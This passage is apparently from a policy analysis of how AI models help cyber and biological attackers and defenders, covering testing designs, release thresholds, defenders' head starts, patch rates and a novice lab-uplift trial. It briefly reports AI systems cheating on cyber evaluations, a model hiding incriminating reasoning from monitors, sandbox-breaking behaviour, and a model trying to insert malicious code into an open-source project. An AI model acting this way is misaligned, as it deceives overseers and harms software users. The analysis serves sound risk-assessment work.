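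Subtraction can also give too optimistic a result. Suppose a defensive tool prevents four capable attacks a year when attackers have no AI. It may prevent none once attackers learn to evade it. In the main example, if AI helped attackers evade the improved defence so that it stopped only 92% of capable attempts, 1.6 attacks a year would succeed with AI on both sides. Neither one-sided test would reveal this, so testers have to run the condition with AI on both sides rather than calculate its result from the other conditions.

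Testers also have to account for defenders who don't use the model. If attacks fall evenly on all targets, and a share *g* of targets have defenders who use it, the number of successful attacks a year once attackers have it is

0.4 × *g* + 2 × (1 − *g*)

If half of the targets use it, 1.2 attacks succeed each year. To stay within the example's tolerance of one a year, at least 62.5% of targets must use it, or more if attackers deliberately choose targets that don't.

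Existing tests cover only some of the four conditions. Zero Energy had an AI attacker and no AI defender, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran their networks both with and without an AI defender. To complete the comparison, testers would need to run the same networks against human attackers, or attackers using older tools, with and without AI helping the defence.

This is expensive mainly because of the human attackers. Suppose AI on the defending side cuts attackers' success from 60% to 30%. Testers would need about 42 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Zero Energy's median cost of $168 a run, the 84 runs with an AI attacker would cost about $14,000. The 84 runs with human attackers would take 1,680 hours of skilled work if each lasted 20 hours, as AISI estimates for "The Last Ones". Replacing the people with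 older software tools would be cheaper, but the test would then measure the gain over those tools, not over human experts.

Results also depend on what the defender is allowed to do. A test range that lets an agent disconnect any server will overstate the help to an organisation where a person must approve each step. Testers could run one version with automatic responses and another with a delay for approval. They could also report how much ordinary service continued in each, since otherwise a defender that switched off the whole network would get a perfect score.

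Evaluators should also check how each side won. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI attacker collected 19 flags on a training network, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could confirm only 14 of the flags. A test would underestimate the defence if the attacker cheated and overestimate it if the defender had seen the planned attack.

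### Should a capability threshold count defensive uses?

AISI's November 2024 template for "inability" arguments shows how to argue that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. AISI says the template covers part of a safety case. A developer can no longer rely on that argument once its model can carry out serious attacks, even if the model also helps defenders. It is still unsettled whether defensive uses should then count when the developer decides if a model has crossed a threshold.

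One approach is to leave defenders out of the test, as OpenAI's Critical level does, and consider them only when deciding who gets access. Like a static assumption about defences, this keeps the test simple and excludes protection that may never arrive.

The argument for counting help to defenders is that a threshold is meant to limit harm. In the four-condition example, when everyone uses the model, there are 0.4 successful attacks a year, the same as before the model existed. A threshold based on attack skill alone would treat this model like one that gave defenders no help and raised the number to two a year. That could lead a developer to withhold a model from people who would use it to repair their systems.

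An assessor can combine the two approaches, because different decisions involve different conditions. If thieves steal a model before its release, attackers have it and most defenders don't. A threshold for how well a developer protects its weights should therefore use the figure for attackers only, which is two attacks a year in the example. For a general release, an assessor could use the figure for both sides, adjusted for the share of defenders who use the model. If 25% of them use it, the result is 1.6 attacks a year, which is still above the tolerance.

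This still leaves a disagreement about how to add up gains and losses. Suppose a release prevents 30 successful attacks a year on banks and causes 20 more on small clinics. A threshold based only on the total would allow the release, because there would be ten fewer attacks overall. A threshold that limited the added risk to any group would block it, and the developer would have to protect the clinics first or restrict access to the model.

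## Should a release decision count on a head start for defenders?

A developer may give defenders its model before everyone else so that clinics and banks are protected before criminals can use it. This gives defenders a head start, a period when they can use a capability before attackers have it. If defenders repair their systems in that time, the later release does less harm. But a developer often has to decide on a release before the repairs are made, so an assessor has to judge how far to count on them.

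### Where the idea comes from

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread, which it calls adaptation. Society can make harmful use harder or riskier, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards, for instance with spare infrastructure and rapid repair plans.

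Some argue that restrictions on a given capability weaken over time because it becomes cheaper to reproduce. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls this head start an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can make it end later by delaying open releases, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting better. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make.

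In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed differential access, or giving defenders better access to AI cyber capabilities than attackers get. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches. Developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, control the distribution of medium-risk ones, and deny high-risk ones by default to all but selected defenders.

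### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began close to the strictest approach. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it did this because similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

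On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

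A week later, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a guarded model for everyone, alongside the restricted Mythos 5 (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations.

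Anthropic then widened access in a different form. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but could not instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier verification programme to security teams and moved Glasswing members into one of the tiers. In late November its newest model of this class, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted organisations, while everyone could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

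### Daybreak and the release of Astra

OpenAI has generally favoured wider access with graduated safeguards. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's trusted-access programme gave qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. In August OpenAI split its Daybreak programme for defenders into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The Red tier gets the more advanced cyber models.

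On 1 September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, and released the model broadly two days later. It had delayed parts of development and release for several weeks while strengthening safeguards, which it then judged sufficient. Astra's advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

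OpenAI followed on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it also rates Critical, for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits.

The broad releases of Fable and Astra changed what the head start depends on. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, an attacker first had to get access to it. Once anyone can use a version with safeguards, defenders stay ahead only while those safeguards stop attackers from using its full abilities. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. This is one reason for concern because OpenAI's monitors check that reasoning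 for signs of unauthorised actions.

### How long does a lead last?

A head start ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated how long that takes by comparing two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. On the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

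AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The seven-month figure is less certain because it comes from fewer tests. It is also too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best even when it was released.

AISI warns against projecting this gap onto the newest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. A large jump could take longer to copy. Defenders' head start could also be shorter than the open-weight lag, because safeguards may fail, someone may steal a model, or another company may release an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many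 other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Attackers may also pay less once they catch up, which could lead to more attempts. AISI estimated that a full attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

### How much can defenders repair in that time?

Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining exposed systems every 90 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

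share exposed = 0.5^(*t*/90)

About 40% remain after four months and 20% after seven. These figures are optimistic, because some owners never repair their systems and repairs don't start on the day defenders receive the model. The table accounts for both factors. It also shows the number of successful attacks per year under the assumptions of the earlier example, in which attackers have AI and defences stop 98% of capable attempts on repaired systems and 90% on the rest.

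| Assumption | Exposed after 4 months | Attacks a year | Exposed after 7 months | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half repaired every 90 days | 40% | 1.03 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Same, but 10% never repaired | 46% | 1.13 | 28% | 0.85 |
| Same, and repairs start after 60 days | 67% | 1.47 | 38% | 1.01 |

The example sets a limit of one successful attack a year. Under the simplest assumption, defenders reach that limit after 127 days, just too late for a four-month lead. With the tail and the late start, they need 214 days, slightly too long for a seven-month lead. A release decision that relies on the head start can therefore depend on a difference of a few weeks.

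Open-source repair has been much slower than this. In late May, 1,499 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had no known patch, and by 2 November it had counted only 532 more patches. Even if all 532 fixed flaws from the May group, 65% of that group would still have been unpatched after 164 days. That implies a half-life of about 260 days, though this estimate is rough because Anthropic's count of patches is incomplete. At that rate, 73% of flaws would remain unpatched after four months and 57% after seven, not counting the time owners take to install the patches.

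A defender's lead also depends on when it gets access. The next table applies the four- and seven-month lags to Mythos Preview only as an illustration, so attackers catch up on 7 August or 7 November. It assumes each organisation starts repairs when it gets access and fixes half of its remaining exposed systems every 90 days.

| Access from | Lead until 7 August | Still exposed | Lead until 7 November | Still exposed |
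|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (first Glasswing members) | 122 days | 39% | 214 days | 19% |
| 2 June (expansion) | 66 days | 60% | 158 days | 30% |
| 21 August (scans for business customers) | None | 100% | 78 days | 55% |
| 6 October (wider verification programme) | None | 100% | 32 days | 78% |

The seven-month figure applies only to founding members, so an assessor would be wrong to apply it to every organisation. Organisations outside the programme can still benefit if a member fixes software they use, but only once they install the fix.

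### Measured and expected hardening

Hardening means making systems more difficult to attack, for example by removing flaws. By the time a developer releases a model, some hardening has already happened, and assessors can measure it by repeating earlier attacks or checking which systems have the fixes. They have to forecast the rest. For example, *The Vanguard USA* summarizes other outlets' coverage of OpenAI's work on Linux, in which one account describes the flaws as already patched, while another mentions only "prepared" patches for 948 potential issues. The benefit of a patch is still a forecast until owners install it.

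Even hardening with measured results protects software only for a limited time. Mozilla has spent the year strengthening Firefox with successive Claude models, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's scans, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber separately found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity.

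The earlier work can still be useful despite these findings. An attacker using an open-weight model with last spring's abilities would face a browser that defenders had already searched for flaws with better models. Hardening done with one model protects best against attackers whose models are no better, and less against those with a newer one. An assessor should therefore record which model defenders used, just as someone testing an identity check should record which imitation tools they used.

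### The case for counting expected hardening

If a developer could count only completed repairs when deciding on a release, it might wait for those repairs and never give defenders the model they need to make them. Critical software would then remain unrepaired.

Delay also does harm if attackers will get similar tools anyway. Suppose an open-weight equivalent will appear in seven months. If the developer gives defenders its model now, and they repair half of the remaining systems every 90 days, there are 0.72 successful attacks a year in the example when the equivalent arrives. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, there are two a year. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the restrictions removed.

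The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws is more effective than tiering access to the best tools. This is a fair criticism of a programme that restricts access without speeding up repair. But defenders have to patch flaws before attackers find them, and restricting access can give them time to do so.

These arguments most strongly support giving vetted defenders early access. They give less support to a general release, because a developer can widen access in stages and measure repairs before each expansion.

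### The objections

Repairs can take longer than expected. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of its vulnerability reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window. By November, that window had closed for all of those reports, and most still had no known patch. An assessor who counted on the expected patches in May would have assumed protection that did not exist six months later.

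Access is also unequal. Critics worry that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, a role reflected in the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Glasswing had about 200 members in June, at most 0.2% of the hundreds of thousands who Anthropic thought would need access. The percentage understates the programme's reach, since Anthropic estimated that an attack on any one of most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. But Lawfare objects that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. A small hospital, for example, may need an engineer more than it needs a model. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) calls the company programmes important but limited, and argues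 that the US government should lead a larger effort.

Wider access makes leaks more likely. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Glasswing members use a hosted model and do not receive its weights, so a careless member can lose control of an account but not of the model. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance each month of letting an attacker use its account. Over four months, the chance of at least one such breach is 18% with 50 organisations and 55% with 200. Giving users only scan results and patches reduces this risk, as does closing a compromised account quickly.

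Developers also judge their own releases, although they earn money from them. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and Anthropic announced Fable 5 within a week of saying it lacked adequate safeguards. Either judgement may have been correct. Outside organisations also test the models, and AISI and METR both examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. These tests show what a model does, but to verify a claim about a head start, someone must also check how many systems defenders have repaired.

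### Defences that take years

A head start of a few months helps defenders more with software than with most other defences. A company can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Western regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in about 11 months, which was exceptionally fast and depended on years of earlier research. Much of the world waited considerably longer for doses.

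Better ventilation can reduce the spread of airborne disease, but builders have to install it one building at a time. If half of the remaining buildings got it every ten years, 96% would still lack it after seven months. An assessor who credited such a programme as much as automatic browser updates would greatly overstate the protection in place by then.

Some biological defences are quicker. Toner suggested stockpiling protective equipment and screening access to key materials, both of which a government could start within months. She also thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because the danger was foreseeable. For slow defences, early forecasts are therefore more useful than a short delay in release. AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't show how long a lead would last in biology.

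### What evidence would justify a release?

The most useful evidence is the share of all affected systems that have the fix on a stated date. That total should include systems that nobody will ever repair. Someone other than the developer should measure this share, for example by scanning the internet or testing a random sample of organisations.

The assessor also needs the share of systems repaired in different groups, because attackers can choose the least protected group. If large and small companies have equal numbers of systems, an average of 60% can mean that large companies have repaired 90% of theirs and small companies only 30%.

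A release decision can give partial credit for expected repairs if the assessor discounts them by defenders' past performance. Suppose defenders have protected 40% of systems and promise to protect another 30% before attackers catch up, but in the previous round they achieved only half of what they promised. The assessor would count half of the promised 30%, for a total of 55%. The release would then fail the test, because staying within the example's tolerance requires 62.5%, whereas full credit for the promise would bring the total to 70% and the release would pass.

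A developer that releases a model on the expectation that flaws will be repaired also needs to decide in advance what would make it reverse the release. It could commit to narrowing access if repairs were behind schedule on a certain date, or if attackers got around the safeguards. Anthropic's response to the June order shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model on the day it decides to, but also that withdrawing it from everyone is dangerous because defenders lose it too. A better rule would restrict the general version first and let vetted defenders keep their access. Even then, attackers would still know about any flaws they had already found.

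Such a rule cannot apply to an open-weight release, so the developer should count only repairs that someone has already measured, and check that they would still hold as people find better ways to use the released model.

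## Do existing barriers make AI's help to attackers irrelevant?

If existing barriers already stop almost everyone, a developer doesn't have to wait for defenders to fix anything before releasing a model. Some specialists hold a version of this view, mostly about biological weapons. They argue that AI may give attackers good advice, but that attackers are held back by something other than a lack of advice.

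### Skill, motive and downstream defences

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. In one of her examples, a Russian institute in the Soviet era designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the method to the new site took three years of experiments. In her view, AI only adds more written instructions, which a novice can't check for errors.

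*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on materials and equipment. Peppin and colleagues point out that information matters mainly at an early stage, and that an attacker still has to make the agent and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. They found no good evidence that the AI models of 2024 raised the risk, but did not rule out that later models could.

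Another argument is that very few people want to cause mass harm. Yong-Bee Lim writes in the Federation of American Scientists report that intent matters as much as capability. Another paper in the same report notes that states see limited military use in large-scale biological weapons because such weapons are hard to control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that protection against misuse belongs mainly downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can examine the message, the sender and the link. Their argument about where to put defences doesn't show that AI's help to attackers is harmless, because a filter that stops a fixed share of messages lets more through when fraudsters use AI to send more.

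### Product or scarcest input?

Whether existing barriers make AI's help irrelevant depends on how an attacker's requirements combine. As an invented example, suppose 20% of would-be attackers have the written knowledge they need, 5% have the hands-on skill and 50% can get the materials. AI then raises the share with knowledge to 80%.

If having one input says nothing about having the others, the share who succeed is the product:

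share who succeed = *k* × *s* × *m*

If the inputs overlap as much as possible, the scarcest one sets the limit:

share who succeed = the smallest of *k*, *s* and *m*

These are the two extremes, in which barriers are either independent or fully dependent. The scarcest-input model would be right if, for example, everyone with the hands-on skill had learned the theory in the same training and could also get materials. AI would then teach the theory only to people who lacked the hands-on skill and would fail in the laboratory anyway.

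| Situation | Successes per 1,000 attempts, product model | Successes per 1,000 attempts, scarcest-input model |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 50 |
| AI raises knowledge to 80% | 20 | 50 |
| No AI, but skill rises to 40% | 40 | 200 |
| AI raises knowledge to 80%, and skill rises to 40% | 160 | 400 |

In the product model, AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by four however strong the other barriers are, just as it multiplied them by five in the first worked example. A strong enough barrier can keep that number tolerable even with AI, but what is tolerable depends on how much damage each attack does. If attacks that kill a million people go from one every 1,000 years to one every 250, expected deaths rise from 1,000 a year to 4,000.

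In the scarcest-input model, the same AI help adds no successes while skill stays at 5%. If skill rises to 40%, the help doubles successes from 200 to 400. A test that finds no effect today is therefore weak evidence that the help will have no effect once the scarce input is easier to get.

The scarcest-input model also starts from ten times as many successes. A sceptic can't consistently claim both that many barriers multiply to a tiny risk and that AI's help adds nothing. The first claim depends on the product model, in which AI's help does matter, and the second depends on the scarcest-input model, in which the barriers don't multiply.

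Even if few people want to make such a weapon, AI could lead to more attempts by increasing the number of people able to make one. Suppose one in a million people with the ability tries each year. With 30,000 able people, there would be one attempt about every 33 years. If AI helped to enlarge the group tenfold, to 300,000, there would be one about every three years. The share who try might also rise, since some people may not consider such an attack now because they think it is beyond them.

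An experiment could tell the models apart by giving one group AI, another hands-on training, a third both and a fourth neither. If the product model is right, AI would multiply the success rate by the same factor with or without training. In the scarcest-input model, AI would help only people who also had training. Recording where people fail would also be useful, because if skill is the scarce input, better advice should help more people reach the practical steps but not complete them.

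### The trial with novices

Nobody has published that four-way experiment, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a large trial of the AI half in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the misuse classifiers switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory, without technical instruction.

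The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports the results for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

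| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

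A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which was not planned in advance, estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a modest hindrance or a substantial help, but probably not a fivefold gain. An assessor shouldn't compound this single-task estimate across the three tasks in the core sequence. That would give a gain of about 2.9, while the same analysis put the gain for the whole sequence at 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35.

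Nine people completed the sequence, which is between the number expected if the chances of success multiply and the number expected if the scarcest input sets the limit. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the rate for virus production already includes that step. If success at producing a virus and at assembling DNA had been independent, about four people across the two groups would have finished. If the two successes had overlapped as much as possible, 21 would have. The result is only a hint about which model is closer, because each task mixes knowledge with hands-on skill and the numbers are very small.

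### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, novices should fail at the practical work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for the DNA task by going through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 (41%) succeeded.

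Choosing the pieces is computer work rather than bench work, and the AI models often got it wrong. If all 60 people had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, as the product model predicts, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If the people who got bad advice would have failed at the bench anyway, there would still have been 12. The notebooks don't show which is right. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so repeating the trial with them could show which is right.

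Tacit skills also differ greatly in difficulty. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. It argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basics. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit skill. But only 12% of that group produced a virus, and that virus is generally easier to make than influenza.

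Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates false security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. His case shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult practical skills, but it is weaker evidence about biology because chemicals don't die or become contaminated the way living cultures do.

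### How forecasters reacted

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 generalist forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists expected 30% and 40%. Perhaps virologists who have done such work for years no longer notice how much skill it takes, though 17 is a small sample.

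Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six (40%) lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although the institute says most forecasters revised downwards. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They raised their median estimate to 0.7% in response to an imaginary trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, so they expected a fivefold gain in skill to only about double the risk. This forecast fits a product model as well as it fits a belief that other barriers would absorb most of the gain, because the estimate also includes laboratory accidents and presumably attacks by experts, who gain little from help designed for novices. If a third of the original risk came from novices and grew fivefold while the rest stayed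 the same, the total would also rise to 0.7%.

### Newer models, skilled actors and long projects

The trial tested one threat model, as one of the people who ran it stresses in an article for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It didn't test whether AI helps teams of experts to design something new. Participants also received all the materials and equipment, so the trial can't show how much the barriers that Peppin and colleagues emphasise would hinder an attacker. It lasted eight weeks, whereas a real attacker could practise for a year or ask an experienced person for help.

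These omissions affect the results in different directions. More time and better models would probably raise the success rate, but having to find materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate steps together would lower it. Participants also had to learn to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

The barrier argument is harder to make for skilled people. *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article from May, reports Anthropic's finding that PhD-level experts worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone. For people who already have hands-on skill and a laboratory, knowledge may well be the scarce input, so AI's help could matter even in the scarcest-input model.

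A sceptic would reply that every one of those protocols contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment. One evaluator noted that Mythos had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. These errors are a good reason not to assume that faster planning makes success more likely. They are less reassuring about a well-funded group, which can run the experiment, see it fail and correct the protocol. For such groups, the sceptic has to rely more on Ouagrham-Gormley's other points: that producing, stabilising and spreading an agent each require different expertise, and that secrecy makes it harder for a team to learn. The long failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme fits these points, although better advice might have corrected some of its mistakes.

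Automation could reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill, which is scarce. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. The model made programming errors at first but corrected them after receiving the error messages, and the assembly then worked in all three experiments. This removes some pipetting from one step, but somebody still has to obtain, load and maintain the robot, and the experiment didn't involve growing cells or producing a virus. Commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could take over more of the manual work, but they can also refuse dangerous requests. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, some of these companies screen requests and others don't.

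The evidence from biology therefore supports the barrier argument for now, mainly where the attackers are novices. An assessor who relies on the argument should name the scarce input and check regularly whether it is still scarce. For hands-on skill, that means repeating trials like this one with new models. As of May, Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

### Why the argument is weaker for cyberattacks

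In a cyberattack, AI can do the hands-on work as well as give advice. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network, and Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

Sceptics have fair reasons to doubt that AI-run attacks often succeed at present: the simulated network had no security team, the project's maintainer refused the code, and Rapid7 found that few threat reports describe AI as a working part of an attack. But these reasons depend on alert defenders and criminals' slow adoption of AI, and no longer on a shortage of technical skill.

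In both models, AI's help matters if technical skill is what most would-be hackers lack and AI supplies it. In the earlier table, raising the scarce input from 5% to 40% with nothing else changed multiplied successes by eight in the product model and by four in the scarcest-input model.

The other barriers are also lower for hacking. The materials needed are a computer and an internet connection. A failed exploit usually shows within seconds, so an AI agent can try again many times in an hour, while someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a step failed. The rarity of people who want mass harm doesn't help much either, because fraud and ransomware attract people who want money.

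Downstream defences do protect against these attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but unevenly. An organisation that patches promptly and has a security team monitoring its network may stop an AI agent that would take over a neglected one. The argument about existing barriers still mostly holds where an attack needs something that software can't provide. For example, a ransomware group still has to collect and launder its payment, and police can concentrate on that step however well the group's AI breaks into networks.
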